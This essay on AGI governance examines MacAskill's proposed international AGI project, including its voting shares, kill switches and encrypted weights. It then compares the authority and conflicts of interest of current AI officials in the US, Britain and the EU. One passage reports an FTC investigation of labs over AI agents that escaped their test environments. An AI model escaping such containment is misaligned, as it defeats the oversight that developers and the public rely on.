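An international project is attractive to anyone worried about abuse by the appointing authority, partly because an American president cannot dismiss a foreign leader such as the prime minister of Japan. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he calls work in progress. He bases it on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. A private American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

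The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The United States would get 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. MacAskill thinks the United States would not join otherwise. The other founders would share 15% of the equity. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

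Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and what limits to place on the values developers give the AI, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person.

The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the condition about founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This could let the United States take every major decision by itself, because companies can buy equity but get no votes with it. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. With the condition restored, the United States would always need at least five of the other eight founders.

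MacAskill doesn't discuss a director, since a contracted company would do the work. His list of major decisions includes choosing that company but not appointing or dismissing the official who supervises it, so the United States could appoint or dismiss that official alone. If the partners want protection against an American president who installs a loyalist, they should add those two decisions to the list.

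The physical safeguards would give the partners more leverage than their votes would. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists. However, soldiers inside a data centre might disable its kill switch before anyone abroad noticed, and a model has to be unlocked while it is running. Washington would also probably reject a rule that lets six of the other eight founders unlock the weights without American consent.

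MacAskill tentatively favours an international project over a purely American one, mainly because each partner would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. He worries that bureaucracy would cause an international project to fall behind rivals or make a fatal mistake, and that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. He says the United States' partners could get it to accept limits on its power by sharing the cost and guaranteeing the supply of chips, or by threatening to withhold the machines that make them. He considers such threats far from likely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose everything if left out.

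## How do the people appointed so far compare?

None of the AI officials appointed so far runs an AGI project. Governments have put them in charge of coordinating policy, applying AI to science, testing models or enforcing rules. These appointments are the best available evidence of whom governments choose and how much power they give them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the government's official term for AI in general). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in law and finance. He spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up a cybersecurity practice. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, and later chaired the board of an investment company and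 served as a federal prosecutor. He has no background in the tech industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles the other three leaders. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was Virginia's solicitor general and a Senate lawyer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was chief business officer at Uber. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All four have law degrees, and none made a career in AI research.

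The AI post needs no Senate vote, according to UDN's *從華爾街律師到情報首長 傳克萊頓兼任白宮AI沙皇*. The Senate confirmed Clayton in July 2026 to oversee 18 intelligence agencies, and he took on the AI post as well three months later. Trump already knew him well. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that the two play golf together, and that Clayton told Trump on a 2020 golfing trip that he wanted to be a prosecutor in New York. Presidents often appoint people they know, but being friends with the president is weak evidence that an appointee can judge a safety case.

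#### What can it do?

The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which set a 120-day deadline (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It has until 12 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them.

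The task force's members divided their work into three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the one that will set up a system for labs to report incidents, Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement. Kupor's assignment is the oddest, because the government already has a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without this agency the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run the infrastructure.

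The leaders' other jobs give them more power than the force has. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue companies. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. But the Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology, so he would need help to use them.

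#### Ferguson's two roles

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the model evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Stan notes that the force is supposed to coordinate with two of these companies while one of its leaders is investigating them.

The overlap could make labs less candid. A lab that tells Michael about an escaped agent might be giving Ferguson evidence, so its lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible. But an agency that can compel answers may learn things a lab would never volunteer. At a meeting on 12 November, the force discussed letting infrastructure companies report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Similar protection for labs that report promptly would remove some of the conflict.

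The investigation is also less independent than it would have been before *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president could now threaten to fire Ferguson to make him drop the case or pursue it harder.

#### Why be first?

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Khaleej Times. He argued that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet, and that the leading country could handle them better.

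That argument is reasonable for hostile states, but it does not cover an American lab losing control of its own model, which could happen sooner if the lab were hurrying to stay ahead. In September Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with the harm AI causes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly work after the harm has happened, when there is somebody to sue.

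Clayton also compared AI to aviation, where he said the government had promoted the industry and safety together. The history is less encouraging than he suggests, because in 1996 Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's legal duty to promote air travel, after a fatal crash raised doubts about whether one agency should promote both the industry and safety.

#### November and December

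The November meeting produced no mandatory reporting requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The force has made more progress with the White House Accord, a one-page safety pledge that six technology companies signed in September. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join. At first the pledge had no deadlines or penalties.

On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed some dates, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

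- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

These are useful steps, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The second deadline is 12 days before the force's 120 days run out, so unless Trump extends the force, it will have little time to respond if a company is late.

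#### Michael's xAI shares

Michael owned part of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while the Pentagon was doing business with it. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, he disclosed a stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million in March 2025. In July the Pentagon chose xAI's chatbot, Grok, as one of four commercial AI tools for the armed forces. On 18 December the ethics office gave Michael a certificate that let him defer tax on selling his shares. Four days later the Pentagon announced another agreement with xAI. He sold the shares on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million.

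Officials disclose only ranges, which put his gain between $4 million and $24.5 million. The widely quoted $24 million is near the top of that range. The Pentagon says he followed the rules. Under the conflict-of-interest law, the size of the profit matters less than whether he personally took part in decisions about xAI while he held the shares. Requiring officials to sell such shares before they start work would have avoided the question.

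### David Sacks, the first AI czar

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of Trump's second term until March 2026. He influenced policy but did not run an agency. A January 2025 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, made him one of three White House advisers who reviewed everything the government had done under President Biden's order on AI safety. UDN describes him as an advocate of developing AI as fast as possible.

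Sacks worked part-time as a special government employee, a status that normally allows up to 130 days of work a year. This let him stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, he left when his allotted time ran out.

The White House counsel gave him two ethics waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, so that he could work on policies that affected his remaining investments. The waivers described those investments as probably too small to influence him, and noted that he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both fields. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings did not give the value of his remaining investments.

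The White House replied that Sacks had dealt with his potential conflicts and that his knowledge was invaluable to the president. Sacks's spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said the job had cost him money. The number of companies is a poor measure of a conflict, since hundreds of tiny stakes may matter less than one large one. But officials often judge whether an interest is substantial relative to a person's total wealth, which favours the rich. A $1 million stake is only 0.1% of a $1 billion fortune, though that sum would be life-changing for most of the people affected by the policy.

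Sacks still has influence. He co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, which the Super Intelligence Force has asked for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said Sacks would lead the study.

### The Genesis Mission

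Darío Gil has the job most like a project director's. He is an engineer who ran IBM's research division before the Senate confirmed him as the Energy Department's under secretary for science in September 2025. Two months later President Trump created the Genesis Mission, which Gil directs. It aims to connect the department's supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion energy and materials.

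Trump's executive order divides the authority among three people. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the mission and may choose a senior appointee to run it day to day. Gil has that role. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other participating agencies. Gil therefore reports to Wright in his own department and takes guidance from Kratsios in the White House.

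The order also set the department a target of demonstrating the system on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, which is much easier to check than whether America "leads the world" in AI. In July 2026 the programme awarded more than $5 billion to 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each. The total is large for a science programme, but it equals less than 11 days of OpenAI's average commitments to data centres.

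The mission also depends on companies. Wright, Kratsios and Gil met representatives of 24 of them in December 2025 (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). IBM was one of the programme's 24 partners. Gil's knowledge of the company is useful, but someone else should make any decision between IBM and a competitor.

### Britain and the European Union

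In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor in AI companies, to chair its new Frontier AI Taskforce. Two months earlier he had argued in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" should slow down. The taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, started with £100 million. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

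Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most general AI models. He could hire researchers and test models, but he couldn't force a lab to hand over a model or delay a release. The taskforce depended on the labs' cooperation, and a chair who knew their founders was well placed to get it.

Lucilla Sioli, an economist and career official at the European Commission, became the first head of the European Union's AI Office in 2024. The office supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Sioli's office investigates, but the Commission holds the formal power, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

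### The appointments side by side

| | Background | Authority | Money | Checks | Conflicts of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clayton, with the Super Intelligence Force | Law, finance and intelligence | Coordinates and advises | No budget | President and chief of staff | Ferguson is investigating labs; Michael held xAI shares until January 2026 |
| Sacks, AI czar | Venture capital | Advised on policy | No programme budget | White House lawyers and a limit on days worked | Kept investments under waivers |
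| Gil, Genesis Mission | Engineering and corporate research | Runs a science programme | Over $5 billion in July 2026 awards | Energy secretary, science adviser and Congress | Former employer is a partner |
| Hogarth, UK taskforce | AI investment | Tested models if labs agreed | £100 million at the start | Prime minister and technology secretary | Agreed to sell relevant holdings |
| Sioli, EU AI Office | Economics and public administration | Supervises legal rules for AI models | Part of the Commission's budget | Commission and courts | Covered by EU staff rules |

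The two investors, Sacks and Hogarth, had similar conflicts of interest, but Sacks received waivers and Hogarth agreed to sell investments. Hogarth took the job on those terms, so strict rules don't always drive away people with industry experience. But he may have had less to lose than Sacks, and the current head of an AI lab would have more to lose than either.

None of these jobs involves deciding whether to halt a frontier model that the holder's own staff have spent months building, so the appointments show little about willingness to stop, one of the six criteria for a director. Clayton's report to Trump in February will be a better test of candour. It has to assess the risks of AI, and Trump told a technology conference in September that fears about AI were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK.
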